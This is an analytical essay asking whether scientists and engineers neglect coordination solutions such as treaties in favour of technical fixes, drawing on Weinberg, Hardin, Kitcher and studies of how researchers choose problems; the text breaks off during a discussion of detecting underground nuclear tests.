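# Do Technical Research Communities Neglect Coordination as a Response to Risk?

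## What the claim says and how it can be tested

People who study a danger can try to reduce it, broadly, through technical fixes or through coordination. A *technical fix*, such as a vaccine or a safer reactor, is a device or method meant to reduce a danger with little change in how people or institutions behave. A *coordination solution*, such as a law or treaty, is a rule, agreement, norm or joint restraint that reduces a danger by changing what several people, companies or governments do. Critics have long said that scientists and engineers look for technical fixes and overlook coordination, even where it would do as much good or more. This criticism comes up in debates over nuclear weapons, climate change, biological research and artificial intelligence.

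Nobody can test the claim in that form, because it does not specify what the researchers fail to do or what counts as neglect. Here, a field *neglects* an option when it gives the option less effort than its expected benefit warrants, compared with other uses of the same people and money. A field can therefore spend almost nothing on treaties without neglecting them, if treaties are unlikely to be worth the effort or someone else is already handling them.

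### Weinberg's case for the fix

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who worked on the first reactors of the Manhattan Project and later directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the phrase "technological fix" in 1965 (Johnston, 2018, *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*). *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) traces the idea back to Howard Scott, who led a movement of American "technocrats" between the world wars. Scott liked to tell a story in which passengers kept falling off the crowded running boards of streetcars, despite laws, policing and public education, until engineers built cars without platforms.

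Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, turned the anecdote into a general argument about how many people have to decide something. He argued that a social problem exists because many individuals behave in ways that hurt society, and solving it means persuading each of them to behave differently. A technical problem requires far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, mobilising the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple. Weinberg (1966), in *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, a longer lecture from April of the same year, adds that technical success is easy to recognise. It is clear whether an H-bomb has gone off, but nobody can say when a city has been renewed enough. Because he thought technical problems were so much easier, he asked how many social problems one could get around by turning them into technical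 ones.

He gave several examples. Mass production had done more to reduce poverty than redistribution. The intrauterine device required one decision from a woman, while the pill required one every day. Nuclear desalination would supply Southern California with water without having to persuade residents to give up green lawns. Safer cars would reduce road deaths faster than teaching people to drive carefully, a point he took from the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader.

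Weinberg's boldest example was war, for which he thought Edward Teller, the physicist behind the hydrogen bomb, had supplied the nearest thing to a quick fix. Christianity had long tried to end war by making people good, which in Weinberg's view had never worked very well. The bomb could deter leaders without making them better people, because a leader who ordered its use would have perhaps an even chance of dying as a result. Asked whether the great religious leaders or the weapons technologists had given the world a more effective means to peace, Weinberg would "vote for the weapons technologist".

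The example also shows a weakness in the concept. Deterrence works only if it changes how governments behave. The bomb leaves their attitudes unchanged, so it meets the 1966 essay's definition of a fix as something that leaves attitudes alone. But *Beyond the Technological Fix* (Weinberg, 1978) set a stricter test, "little or no alteration of social behavior", and still listed the H-bomb among the examples. Any attempt to sort research into fixes and coordination will meet borderline cases like this one.

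Weinberg called technological fixes incomplete and "metastable", meaning that they hold only until something disturbs them, and he said that they tend to replace one social problem with another. His best example of this weakness was the peace kept by the H-bomb, and his first remedy was more technology, in the form of civil defence and desalting plants. By the end of the essay he had granted nearly all of his critics' objections, including that putting a fix into effect takes social action. He thought technology would "never replace social engineering" but would buy time for it.

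Weinberg meant this literally. Johnston found a letter that Weinberg wrote to President Johnson's science adviser two days after the Watts riots of August 1965 in Los Angeles. In it, he proposed air conditioners for slum dwellings. He reasoned that cooler homes might make riots less likely for long enough that deeper social changes could take hold. He put the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 dwellings. In the published essay, he describes the same idea as "really fanciful."

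Seven periodicals printed the essay within about a year. According to Johnston, the sociologists Eugene Burns and Kenneth Studer accepted safer cars and polio vaccine, which suit values people already hold, but thought poverty far less tractable than Weinberg supposed. Richard Meier, a chemist turned urban planner who had promoted similar ideas a decade earlier, objected to Weinberg's plan for giant nuclear-powered farming and industrial complexes. He said earlier schemes of that type had failed because of problems with settlement, law, custom and marketing. Weinberg replied that social fixes also have bad side effects and go wrong more often than technical ones. His stock example was Marxism, but that is a single very bad case, and comparing how often the two kinds of fix go wrong requires a sample of each.

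### Problems with no technical solution

In February 1966, Weinberg visited the University of California at Santa Barbara and met the biologist Garrett Hardin, who would soon publish the best-known argument for the other side. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) complains that nearly every discussion in the scientific journals assumes that the problem at hand has a technical solution, meaning one that changes only the techniques of the natural sciences and requires little or no change in values or morality. He argues that some problems have no such solution. Hardin took this idea from Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, who had applied it to the nuclear arms race, and illustrated it with tick-tack-toe. No technique can win that game against a competent opponent. A player can hit the opponent over the head or refuse to play, but either would abandon the game.

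Hardin's main model is a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly 1, but shares the loss from overgrazing with all the other herdsmen. If there are ten of them, he bears about a tenth of it. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. A better breed of cattle would not change this incentive, because each owner would still keep the gain and share the loss. Coordination solutions do change it, and they include property rights, limits on entry, and taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it.

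Hardin's own example of a problem with no technical solution was population growth, and Weinberg disagreed with him about it. The fixes that Hardin dismissed, farming the seas and new strains of wheat, would feed more people. Weinberg's fix, the intrauterine device, made it easier to have fewer children. Hardin thought this would not be enough and concluded that the freedom to breed was "intolerable". He also remarked that no prosperous population had a growth rate of zero. Several have since reached zero, and Japan's population is shrinking, without any law on family size. The claim that a problem has no technical solution is therefore a forecast, and a researcher who keeps looking for a fix may turn out to be right.

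Coordination may fail too. Crowe (1969), in *The Tragedy of the Common Revisited*, replied that social scientists were coming to recognise that some problems have no current *political* solution, and that most of the critical problems have neither a technical nor a political one. If so, a critic who says that researchers neglect coordination has to show both that a technical fix will fail and that coordination had a reasonable chance of working.

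A more recent criticism concerns the choice of problem. Evgeny Morozov, in an excerpt from his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here* in the magazine Policy Options, uses "solutionism" for the habit of recasting complex social situations as neat problems with computable answers. He distinguishes this from the older complaint that fixes don't suit messy problems. He argues that solutionists often treat something as a defect when it never was one, such as ambiguity in politics. Weinberg had noticed a milder version of the effect and rather liked it. He thought a "crisp and beautiful" solution helps people focus on the problem it solves, and he doubted that Americans would have worried so much about running out of energy if nuclear power had not been available as a solution.

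Hight and Norbisrath (2021) also defend technology fixes in *The social nature of technology fixes*. They observe that the term has become an insult, and argue that the devices themselves are neutral and that problems arise when people expect a device to settle a question of behaviour.

### Four accusations in one

Weinberg came close to making the charge. At an energy conference in Washington in 1977, he remarked that technologists had given most of the papers, so it was no surprise that social approaches had been "overlooked or set aside". Much of the discussion had dealt with supply, which he thought natural because supply involves a few powerful actors, while cutting demand means getting millions of people to turn off lights and insulate their homes. One participant's impression of one conference is weak evidence, and it is unclear from the remark what the technologists had done wrong.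 There are at least four possibilities, and each can be true while the others are false.

Researchers may *study* coordination too little. They may know a great deal about the danger but do no work on what an agreement would have to contain, who would break it, or how to draft it.

They may *oppose* it. Anyone who codes researchers' statements has to distinguish opposition to the alternative from a preference for a technical fix. Weinberg's water technologist, for example, asks what right an expert has to tell people to use less water, which sounds like opposition, but Weinberg also wrote that he would welcome everything that made water policy more rational.

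Technical research communities may fail to *advocate* coordination. A scientist can believe that a treaty is the best answer and never say so publicly. A field can also campaign for a ban while none of its members studies how the ban would work. In that case, the charge of neglect applies to the field's research but not to its advocacy.

Technical researchers' work may instead *crowd out* coordination, whatever the researchers believe. Morozov makes this accusation when he writes that quick fixes can undermine support for more demanding reforms by promising fast and cheap results. Even if every researcher in a field favoured a treaty, the prospect of their device might persuade politicians that a treaty is unnecessary. Weinberg predicted the opposite, that reformers would use the time a fix gives them. Both predictions can be tested by observing what happens to support for reform once a fix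 arrives or looks likely.

The two are hard to tell apart even in hindsight. Hight and Norbisrath describe a copper smelter in Montana that began poisoning cattle with arsenic within months of opening in 1902. In 1923 its owner installed a device that cut arsenic emissions to about a third. By some estimates, about 25 tons a day still went into the air, and in 1987, six years after the plant closed, the government moved the residents of a nearby town because arsenic had spread there. The device seems to have bought time for the company but not for the public. To show crowding out, however, we would also need evidence that ranchers or regulators would have won stricter limits if the company had no such device to install.

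### What people, money, papers and opinions can show

Testing the claim on a real community involves measuring four things. The most obvious is how many people work on fixes and how many on coordination. A headcount classifies people by their main job, so it misses their other work. It would list Weinberg as a reactor physicist, but he also sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, lobbied for air-conditioned public housing, and set up a civil defence project at Oak Ridge that brought sociologists into a nuclear laboratory.

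Money is a flawed measure for a different reason: the two kinds of work differ greatly in cost. Weinberg wanted about $4 billion a year for desalting plants, while drafting a treaty takes salaries, travel and many meetings. A budget that favours hardware by a thousand to one might therefore be right. Budgets also reflect the choices of funders more than those of researchers. Weinberg pointed out that the great federal laboratories, the institutions most readily available to the government, were built for technology, and he offered this as a reason to direct them towards social problems. A critic could use the same fact to explain why governments end up with technical answers.

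Publications are easy to count, but they measure technical work best, because a new method is normally published as a paper. Work on coordination often produces a draft clause, a briefing or a private letter instead. Much of what historians know about Weinberg's lobbying comes from his files, and a search of journals would not have found it. Fields also differ in how much each researcher publishes, so a count of papers can exaggerate a small difference in effort or hide a large one.

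Opinions stated in surveys and open letters are the most direct evidence of what researchers think, but they take little effort to give and vary with the audience. Johnston found that Weinberg was most confident when addressing graduating engineers and most tentative with social scientists. In a private letter in 1965, Weinberg wondered whether technology might make social science obsolete, but a year later he said in print that technology would never replace social engineering.

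The measures also apply to different accusations. People, money and papers indicate whether a field studies coordination. Surveys can reveal opposition, and a record of public acts, such as testimony or signatures, can reveal silence. None of these measures detects crowding out, which happens among voters, officials and companies, so evidence of it has to come from them.

### Why a lopsided headcount proves nothing

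All four measures record effort, but neglect is a relation between effort and benefit. A small example with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

Suppose a community has 98 people. If x of them do technical work, the benefit is a·ln(1+x), and if y of them work on coordination, the benefit is b·ln(1+y). The logarithms give each kind of work diminishing returns, so the tenth person adds less than the first. The constants a and b set how much each kind of work matters. The community wants to maximize the total benefit, with x + y = 98.

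At the best split, moving a person from one side to the other gains nothing, so an additional person must be worth the same on both sides. An additional person is worth about a/(1+x) in technical work and b/(1+y) in coordination. Setting the two equal gives

(1+x)/(1+y) = a/b.

If the two kinds of work matter equally, the best split is 49 to 49. If technical work matters three times as much, it is 74 to 24. Someone who counts 74 technical researchers and 24 others therefore can't tell whether the community has the best split or has put 25 people in the wrong place. The answer depends on a/b, which a headcount doesn't measure and which is usually what the two sides disagree about.

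The evidence of neglect is stronger if no one works on coordination. If technical work is still three times as important and all 98 people do it, moving one of them to coordination would lose about 0.03b from technical work and gain about 0.69b from coordination. Having no one on coordination is therefore hard to defend, as long as returns diminish in this way and nobody outside the community does the work.

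But there are usually people outside. Chemists who study nerve agents may leave the treaty to diplomats, and make no error in doing so. Suppose that z outsiders already work on coordination, and that they are as good at it as members of the community. The benefit from coordination becomes b·ln(1+z+y), and the best split moves:

| Technical work matters | Outsiders on coordination | Best split of the 98 (technical to coordination) |
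|---|---|---|
| as much as coordination | 0 | 49 to 49 |
| three times as much | 0 | 74 to 24 |
| as much as coordination | 50 | 74 to 24 |
| as much as coordination | 98 | 98 to 0 |

The 74 to 24 split has two possible explanations other than neglect, and even a count of zero can be appropriate. Showing that one community neglects coordination doesn't show that society does. That would require also counting the diplomats, lawyers and officials who work on it, and asking whether all of these groups together do too little.

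The example makes the division of labour look better than it is by treating diplomats and chemists as interchangeable. Diplomats need chemists to tell them which compounds a ban should list, and when an agreement depends on knowledge that only the technical community has, no number of outsiders can fill the gap. Each group may also assume that the other is dealing with the matter. The smooth curve is also a simplification, because a treaty that only half of the necessary parties sign may achieve nothing. In that case, the first few people who work on it produce no benefit and the last few produce nearly all of it, so the best choice can be to commit many people or none.

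### Work that belongs to both sides

*Verification research*, which is technical work on checking whether the parties to an agreement keep it, complicates the count. It is often done by physicists or engineers who build instruments and publish in technical journals, so it would be classed as a fix in most counts. But a detector that reveals cheating doesn't make anyone safer by itself. It is useful because there is an agreement, or could be one, and parties who can catch each other cheating have less reason to refuse to sign.

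Weinberg encountered this in 1978 when he considered the spread of nuclear weapons. Engineers were then studying ways to make reactor fuel harder to use in bombs, for example by mixing in a contaminant so radioactive that thieves could not easily handle it. He expected such measures to work well against theft by small groups. Against governments that wanted a bomb, he thought them important but insufficient, and said that political and institutional mechanisms would also be needed. He also wanted to gather reactors and fuel plants on a few very large sites, partly so that international inspectors could live there and detect diverted material better than visitors making spot checks. The siting plan is an engineering measure intended partly to help an agreement hold.

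In the invented community of 98, suppose that ten of the 74 technical people work on instruments for inspectors. Counting them as coordination workers changes the split from 74 and 24 to 64 and 34, so the ratio falls from about three to one to less than two to one, though nobody has changed jobs. Their work would also make the other 24 coordination workers more productive, since an agreement is more useful if inspectors can check it. The formula can't represent that effect because it adds the two kinds of work together. Any count therefore needs a separate category for verification, and if a published count lacks one, it is worth checking whether it classed the engineers who build inspection instruments as technical or coordination workers.

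## How scientists choose which problems to work on

Counting people, money and papers can show that a field does little work on coordination, but not why. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have studied *problem choice*, or how researchers come to work on one question rather than another, mostly in fields unrelated to averting danger. Their work suggests five reasons why a technical community might not work on agreements and laws: researchers may earn no credit for it, lack the training, find nobody willing to pay for it, have learned to see it as someone else's job, or fear disapproval. These causes leave different traces, so a field's history can help tell them apart. According to a well-known opposing argument, ambition spreads researchers across approaches rather efficiently, in which case there may be less neglect to explain.

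### Credit from peers

*Credit* is the recognition, posts and grants that researchers earn for results their peers value. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in 1975 that a scientific field is a contest for authority in which scientists' rivals are largely also their judges. Ambitious scientists therefore pick problems that their rivals consider important. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, whose 1979 book *Laboratory Life* was based on a long stay in a Californian biology laboratory, compared credit to capital. Recognition brings grants, grants pay for equipment and staff, the staff produce data and papers, and the papers bring more recognition. A physicist who spends two years helping diplomats draft a treaty clause drops out of this cycle, because the clause earns no citations and the work leaves a two-year gap in the next grant application.

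Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013; final version in *American Sociological Review*, 2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured how strongly credit favours safe choices in biomedical chemistry. From about 6.5 million abstracts, they built a network that links two chemicals once a paper has mentioned both. A paper can repeat known links, add a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a new chemical. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in published work were repeats. Possible new links outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008, yet the share of new work hardly changed.

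Papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, papers with a new link 11.00, and papers with a new chemical 12.90. These averages make risky work look better because they leave out projects that failed and never became papers. A researcher who only wanted citations should try new links only if such projects succeed at least 76% as often as safe ones (8.38 divided by 11.00), and new chemicals only if they succeed at least 65% as often. Foster and colleagues thought success rates that high were unlikely, but this was a judgement, since they could not observe the failures. They also found that the winners of 137 scientific prizes had taken the risky routes more often than typical authors, which suggests that some researchers take risks in the hope of lasting fame.

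All these chemists were choosing among chemistry problems, any of which could have earned them credit from other chemists. Work on an agreement may earn them none, so the desire for credit probably discourages it more strongly, although the study did not test this. If so, most researchers who work on coordination would be people who no longer need credit, such as prize winners and professors late in their careers. Younger researchers would probably join where the work yields papers in their own journals. Physicists, for example, would probably work on instruments for inspectors well before they worked on drafting treaties.

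### The cost of changing subject

Researchers may also avoid coordination because they would be bad at it, at least for the first few years. In 1978, the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman noted that theoretical commitments can lead scientists to treat a known gap in knowledge as not worth studying (recounted in Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010, *Undone Science*). That same year, Thomas Gieryn examined both why scientists keep their research problems and why they change them. Economists have since tried to estimate the cost of changing problems.

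In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health, which offer money for research on named topics. He compared the wording of each call with scientists' earlier abstracts to estimate how far they would have to move from their past work to apply. The money had some effect on whether scientists applied, but similarity to their past work had a much larger one. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of his results, puts the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity at roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

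According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The American Council on Science and Health gives an example of a move of about this size: a vaccine researcher switches to a different virus but keeps the same research animal and approach. Many scientists went back to their old topics when the grant ended. The published abstract says only that a small change requires "a substantial amount of funding", and Myers adds that the calls seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the cost. None of the calls asked a virologist to work on treaty inspections. That move is much larger than a change of virus and presumably costs more, but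 these data don't show how much more.

Researchers who do change direction tend to fare worse. In 2025, Ryan Hill and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the impact of a scientist's new work falls steeply the further it lies from their earlier work, which they called the pivot penalty. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who switch fields face a penalty as early as doctoral admissions, before they have much expertise or reputation to lose. A letter from a recommender who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of this penalty. The switchers who were admitted were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

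Some evidence points the other way. *Become a better you* (2021) found that scientists who moved further from their original area were more likely to have more impact with their later papers than with their earlier ones. However, this comparison leaves out anyone whose move ended their research career, because they have no later papers to compare.

If training is the obstacle, new funding should do little to increase coordination work in the short run. That work should come from newcomers, from lawyers and political scientists, or from technical people whose existing skills carry over. Senior scientists have the most to lose by retraining, so they should rarely study coordination, though they may well advocate it, since signing a letter takes no retraining. The credit explanation implies instead that senior scientists should be the first to both study and advocate coordination.

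### AI tools and data-rich questions

AI tools may be strengthening the pull towards tractable problems. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024) examined 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025 and identified 310,957 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

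To compare breadth, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together, and measured how much of the space a sample of papers spanned. Samples of AI papers spanned 4.63% less than samples of other papers. The availability of data seemed to be a major reason, while funding priorities explained almost none of the difference. This gap between the two groups doesn't mean that science as a whole narrowed by 4.63%, since AI papers made up under 1% of the total. Most of the data predate large language models, and the results for those models are preliminary.

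Even a small pull towards problems with plentiful data matters for research on coordination, because there have been few arms control treaties and each one differs from the rest. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) warns that if AI concentrates attention on questions that computers can handle, researchers who work on socially important problems with little data will be at a disadvantage. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that developers train and evaluate AI systems with numerical scores, which favours problems that can be expressed as a number. For instance, a system that searches for materials that conduct ions well reflects a human decision to leave aside whether those materials can be manufactured or recycled.

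AI may also make it easier to change subject. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI agents chose their own questions in five runs and took each one to a revised paper without research input from people. They were told to apply a new technology to a societal problem, and they drifted towards a small set of well-documented resources. In earlier trials, where the field was computer science, the same model had picked caches and document retrieval. It turned to societal problems after the researchers changed one sentence of the instructions, whereas the scientists in Myers's working paper wanted an extra million dollars a year for a much smaller move. But the people who wrote the instructions still chose the area, and they had already favoured a technical fix by having the agents start from a technology and look for a problem.

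### Who pays for the research

Researchers may want to study coordination and find that no one will fund it. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, David Hess and colleagues use the title phrase for research that some group wants but that funders and institutions leave undone. They argue that political and industrial elites set the agendas of both public and private funders, and that research tends to follow those elites' interests because it is expensive. They call this only a tendency, since elites disagree among themselves and some research needs little money.

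Their most relevant case is a dispute over chlorine in the Great Lakes region. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an official US-Canadian body, called for industry to phase out most uses of chlorine. They argued that governments should treat the thousands of chlorinated chemicals as one dangerous class. Regulators and the chemical industry insisted on judging each substance separately. Supporters of the phase-out replied that nobody could finish testing so many substances and by-products.

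A phase-out is a coordination solution, but this one depended on technical research into substitutes for chlorine. The industry had spent decades developing chlorine chemistry and had little reason to pay for alternatives, and few chemists specialised in them. The commission and Greenpeace dropped the proposal in the mid-1990s, after the industry resisted it and both governments refused it. In 2001, governments signed a treaty covering twelve persistent pollutants. All twelve were chlorinated, but negotiators had picked each one on its own record. So a field can neglect coordination by leaving out technical work that an agreement would need.

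Another case concerns checks on whether companies follow the rules. People living beside refineries in California and Louisiana used cheap devices called buckets to collect air over a few minutes, often during an accident or a flare. Regulators usually sampled for 24 hours every sixth day, and the legal limits were averages over hours or years. When activists announced that a sample taken near a Louisiana refinery in 2001 contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene, experts rejected the comparison because a reading of a few minutes cannot be compared with a long-term average. The objection was reasonable under the law, but the regulators' sampling also revealed little about how short peaks affect residents' health. Shell later began monitoring the air in another Louisiana town where residents had used buckets, and it too measured long-term averages.

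Giving the public a say over funding does not always change the research agenda. At a British breast cancer charity that relied on donations, many volunteers thought it inappropriate to tell scientists what to study, and environmental causes of the disease remained a marginal topic.

Frickel and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold in other fields, since they studied four cases, three of which concern the environment and health. Undone science is also easier to identify than neglect, because it requires only that some group wants research that hasn't been done.

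If funders are the main cause, a new funder with different interests should produce a visible body of coordination research within a few years. The training explanation implies the opposite. Scientists employed by companies that an agreement would restrict would also do less of this work than academics with the same skills, even if they held the same opinions.

### What engineers learn to leave out

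Some technical people may never have thought of laws and agreements as part of their job. Cech (2014), in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, asked whether engineering degrees encourage this attitude. Cech surveyed 326 students (sample size from Glessmer's 2025 summary) on how important they found professional and ethical responsibility, understanding the consequences of technology, understanding how people use machines, and social consciousness, which included helping others in need. The students attended a large state school, an elite technical school, a private liberal arts college and an engineering-only college (NSPE, *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?*, 2014). They answered once a year for four years and again 18 months after graduation (EdTech Magazine, 2013).

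Engineering students' concern for public welfare declined during their degree and did not recover among those who took engineering jobs. UNC Charlotte's *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education* notes in its summary that students also saw ethics, policy and writing as less central to their programmes than mathematics and science. Cech linked these perceptions to the students' weaker concern and concluded that the programmes were partly responsible.

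All 326 students were studying engineering, so some of the decline may reflect changes that most students go through at that age. Another group of engineering students, followed through their degrees, kept a steady level of social consciousness and consistently put health and safety first. Concern for the public is also different from interest in agreements, since an engineer can care a great deal about public safety and believe that building a safer reactor is the best way to protect it.

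If professional culture leads researchers to neglect coordination, it should affect their opinions as well as their work. They would describe policy as outside their field even when offered funding to work on it, and engineers would hold different views from people with other training who work on the same danger. If researchers say in surveys that they want a treaty but do no work on one, the problem is more likely to be credit, training or money.

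### Topics that researchers avoid

Disapproval can keep researchers away from some topics, including technical fixes. Joanna Kempner, who also co-wrote *Undone Science*, and her colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious US universities, in fields from neuroscience to sociology, about "forbidden knowledge", meaning research that scientists avoid because they consider it taboo or too contentious. Formal rules explained some of what the researchers avoided, but more often they had learned an unwritten limit by seeing what happened to a colleague who crossed it.

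Some researchers were afraid of animal rights activists. They said colleagues had received threatening letters or razor blades in envelopes, and one said he would not work with primates for this reason. Alcohol researchers avoided trials that teach alcoholics to drink in moderation, and they blamed this avoidance on the success of Alcoholics Anonymous in defining treatment as lifelong abstinence. Several researchers were also very reluctant to study the health benefits of handing out clean needles or free condoms.

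Clean needles come close to being a technical fix, because they reduce infections without requiring anyone to stop using drugs. In this case, the people who wanted drug users to change their behaviour discouraged research on clean needles, the opposite of what critics of technical fixes usually complain about. Kempner and her colleagues chose fields that would show the range of such experiences, so their interviews cannot establish how common those experiences are.

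If a taboo keeps scientists away from a problem, they should express more interest in it in private than in public, and work on it should increase soon after a respected scientist discusses it openly, even if funding has barely changed. The taboo should also discourage work on alternatives to whichever option the community already favours. In a field committed to restraint, the neglected option may be a technical fix.

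### How ambition can spread researchers out

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher gives a reason to expect less neglect than all this suggests. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule, either by studying X-ray photographs or by building models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with the photographs, so everyone uses them, and the whole community fails if only the models would have worked. In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning the prize for the discovery, and they do better.

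A numerical example shows why. Kitcher supposes that when n people use a method, it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's maximum chance of success and k determines how quickly the chance approaches p as more people join. Suppose there are 100 chemists and two methods, with p = 0.6 for method A and p = 0.3 for method B. For both methods k = 0.2, so ten people are enough to give a method 86% of its maximum chance. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed, so the chance that one of them succeeds is the sum of their separate chances. He also assumes that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win the prize.

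With all 100 chemists on A, the community succeeds 60% of the time, and each chemist has a 0.6% chance of the prize. The first to switch to B has a 5.4% chance, because nobody else shares it. As others follow, each chemist's chance falls on B and rises on A. They stop switching at 67 on A and 33 on B, where each has about a 0.9% chance and nobody gains by moving. Kitcher's general formula for the number on A is p₁N/(p₁ + p₂), where N is the size of the community. With the 67–33 split, the community succeeds 90% of the time. A planner would choose 52 and 48, but that would raise the community's chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

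In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) makes a related case for the priority rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it, however close the others were. He explains the rule as a way to divide resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. On this view, a field with few people working on coordination may have about the right number. We would expect researchers to move into coordination when technical approaches become crowded, and to stop when coordination becomes crowded too.

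Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon doubt that the result is robust. Slightly weakening two key assumptions makes the models behave quite differently, according to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the University of Pennsylvania's description of their project. Kitcher's prize-seekers know how many colleagues use each method and how likely each method is to work. He defends this assumption as an idealised version of the ordinary sense that too many people are doing the same thing.

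Kitcher also found a case in which ambition fails to draw scientists to a second method. Some methods achieve little until enough people work on them, so the first person to switch gains nothing, and a large community can stay stuck on the first method. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve the problem by moving whole groups at once. Work on a treaty may well need a similar critical mass.

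### When the two approaches earn different credit

In Kitcher's example, the prize is the same whichever method finds the structure. Suppose instead that A is a technical fix and B is an agreement, and that colleagues give less credit for success with B because they do not regard it as science. Keeping the same invented numbers and the same rule for switching gives these results:

| Credit for success with B, compared with A | People on A and B | Chance that the community succeeds |
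|---|---|---|
| the same | 67 and 33 | 90% |
| half | 81 and 19 | 89% |
| a quarter | 91 and 9 | 85% |
| a tenth | 100 and 0 | 60% |

A moderate gap in credit does little harm here, because a few people can achieve most of what B could contribute. If B's relative credit falls below about a ninth, even the first person has no reason to switch, and the community gets none of that contribution. The argument from ambition therefore holds if coordination work earns somewhat less credit than technical work, but not if it earns almost none.

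Political scientists can earn credit for work on arms control in their own discipline. It is harder to earn credit for work that needs knowledge of both chemistry and political science, such as deciding how much undetected cheating a treaty can tolerate. Chemists may see it as politics, while political scientists may find it too technical to judge. Moving people between fields is also difficult. Kitcher acknowledges that retraining may hinder a good division of researchers between fields. *Some remark on the division of cognitive labor* concludes that planning who gets trained and recruited is therefore essential, even for switches between methods.

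The prize may also be hard to award. Kitcher assumes everyone can recognise a correct answer, and Strevens's rule depends on someone getting there first. When a treaty works, the evidence is that a disaster did not happen, and sceptics can say it would not have happened without the treaty either. Hundreds of officials, advisers and campaigners may have contributed over decades, and none of them was first in the way that a chemist can be first to find the structure of a molecule.

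## Nuclear physicists, test bans and missile defence

The physicists who built the atomic bomb are evidence against the view that technical people overlook agreements. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 68 colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb. *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) reports that Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and his colleagues repeatedly urged the government to brief Soviet scientists and propose a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons.

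But a petition takes little effort, and physicists went on to design the hydrogen bomb and several generations of missile defence. The disputes over nuclear testing and missile defence are better evidence, because physicists put years of work into them and took sides in public.

### Wiesner and York on the arms race

Hardin borrowed the phrase "no technical solution" for his essay on the commons from Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, who had both spent their careers on military technology. Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and then head of research at the Pentagon. In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban*, Wiesner and York (1964) argued that American military power had grown steadily since the Second World War while the country's security had shrunk. A Soviet attack could have caused millions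 of casualties in the early 1950s, tens of millions by the late 1950s and around 100 million by 1964. They thought the Soviet Union's position was similar but much worse.

Most of the article explains why defence could not reverse this trend. In the Battle of Britain, shooting down 10% of the attackers was enough, because a German bomber then delivered only about ten loads of high explosive before being shot down. An attacker with thermonuclear missiles can send ten at every important target and needs only one to get through, so a defence that destroys 90% of them still fails. The defender also starts late, because designing a defence requires knowing something about the weapon it has to stop.

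Their main example was Nike-Zeus, an interceptor missile system meant to protect the 50 to 70 largest American urban areas. While engineers were developing it, the designers of offensive missiles developed decoys and rockets that released several warheads, and the Pentagon abandoned Nike-Zeus. Even on schedule, the system would not have been fully deployed until the end of the 1960s, and by then it might have coped only with the missiles of the early 1960s.

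Wiesner and York thought research on defence had to continue, partly because it was the best way to discover the tricks that defeat a defence. The Pentagon was spending about $200 million a year on such exploratory work. They objected to looking for safety in science and technology *only*, and proposed a ban on all nuclear tests, whose inspection procedures would build enough trust for disarmament to follow. This proposal gets about a paragraph, after pages on radar, decoys and blast shelters. The article therefore makes a strong case that the technical fix would fail, but offers little support for the claim that coordination would succeed.

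It also appeared a month before a presidential election. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was attacking the government for failing to develop new weapons, and Wiesner was a founding member of a group of scientists campaigning for President Johnson.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

A ban on all nuclear tests requires a way to detect underground tests. Explosions in the air or the sea can be detected through sound, radio waves or radioactive debris, but a deep underground explosion sends out only seismic waves. An inspector has to pick the signal out of the background noise, match it with signals from the same event at other stations, locate the source, and decide whether it was an explosion or an earthquake.

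In 1958, experts accepted only one test for telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the first wave to arrive should move the ground upwards at every distant station. In an earthquake, the first movement is downwards at some stations. If the event is small, however, noise can hide the first movement.

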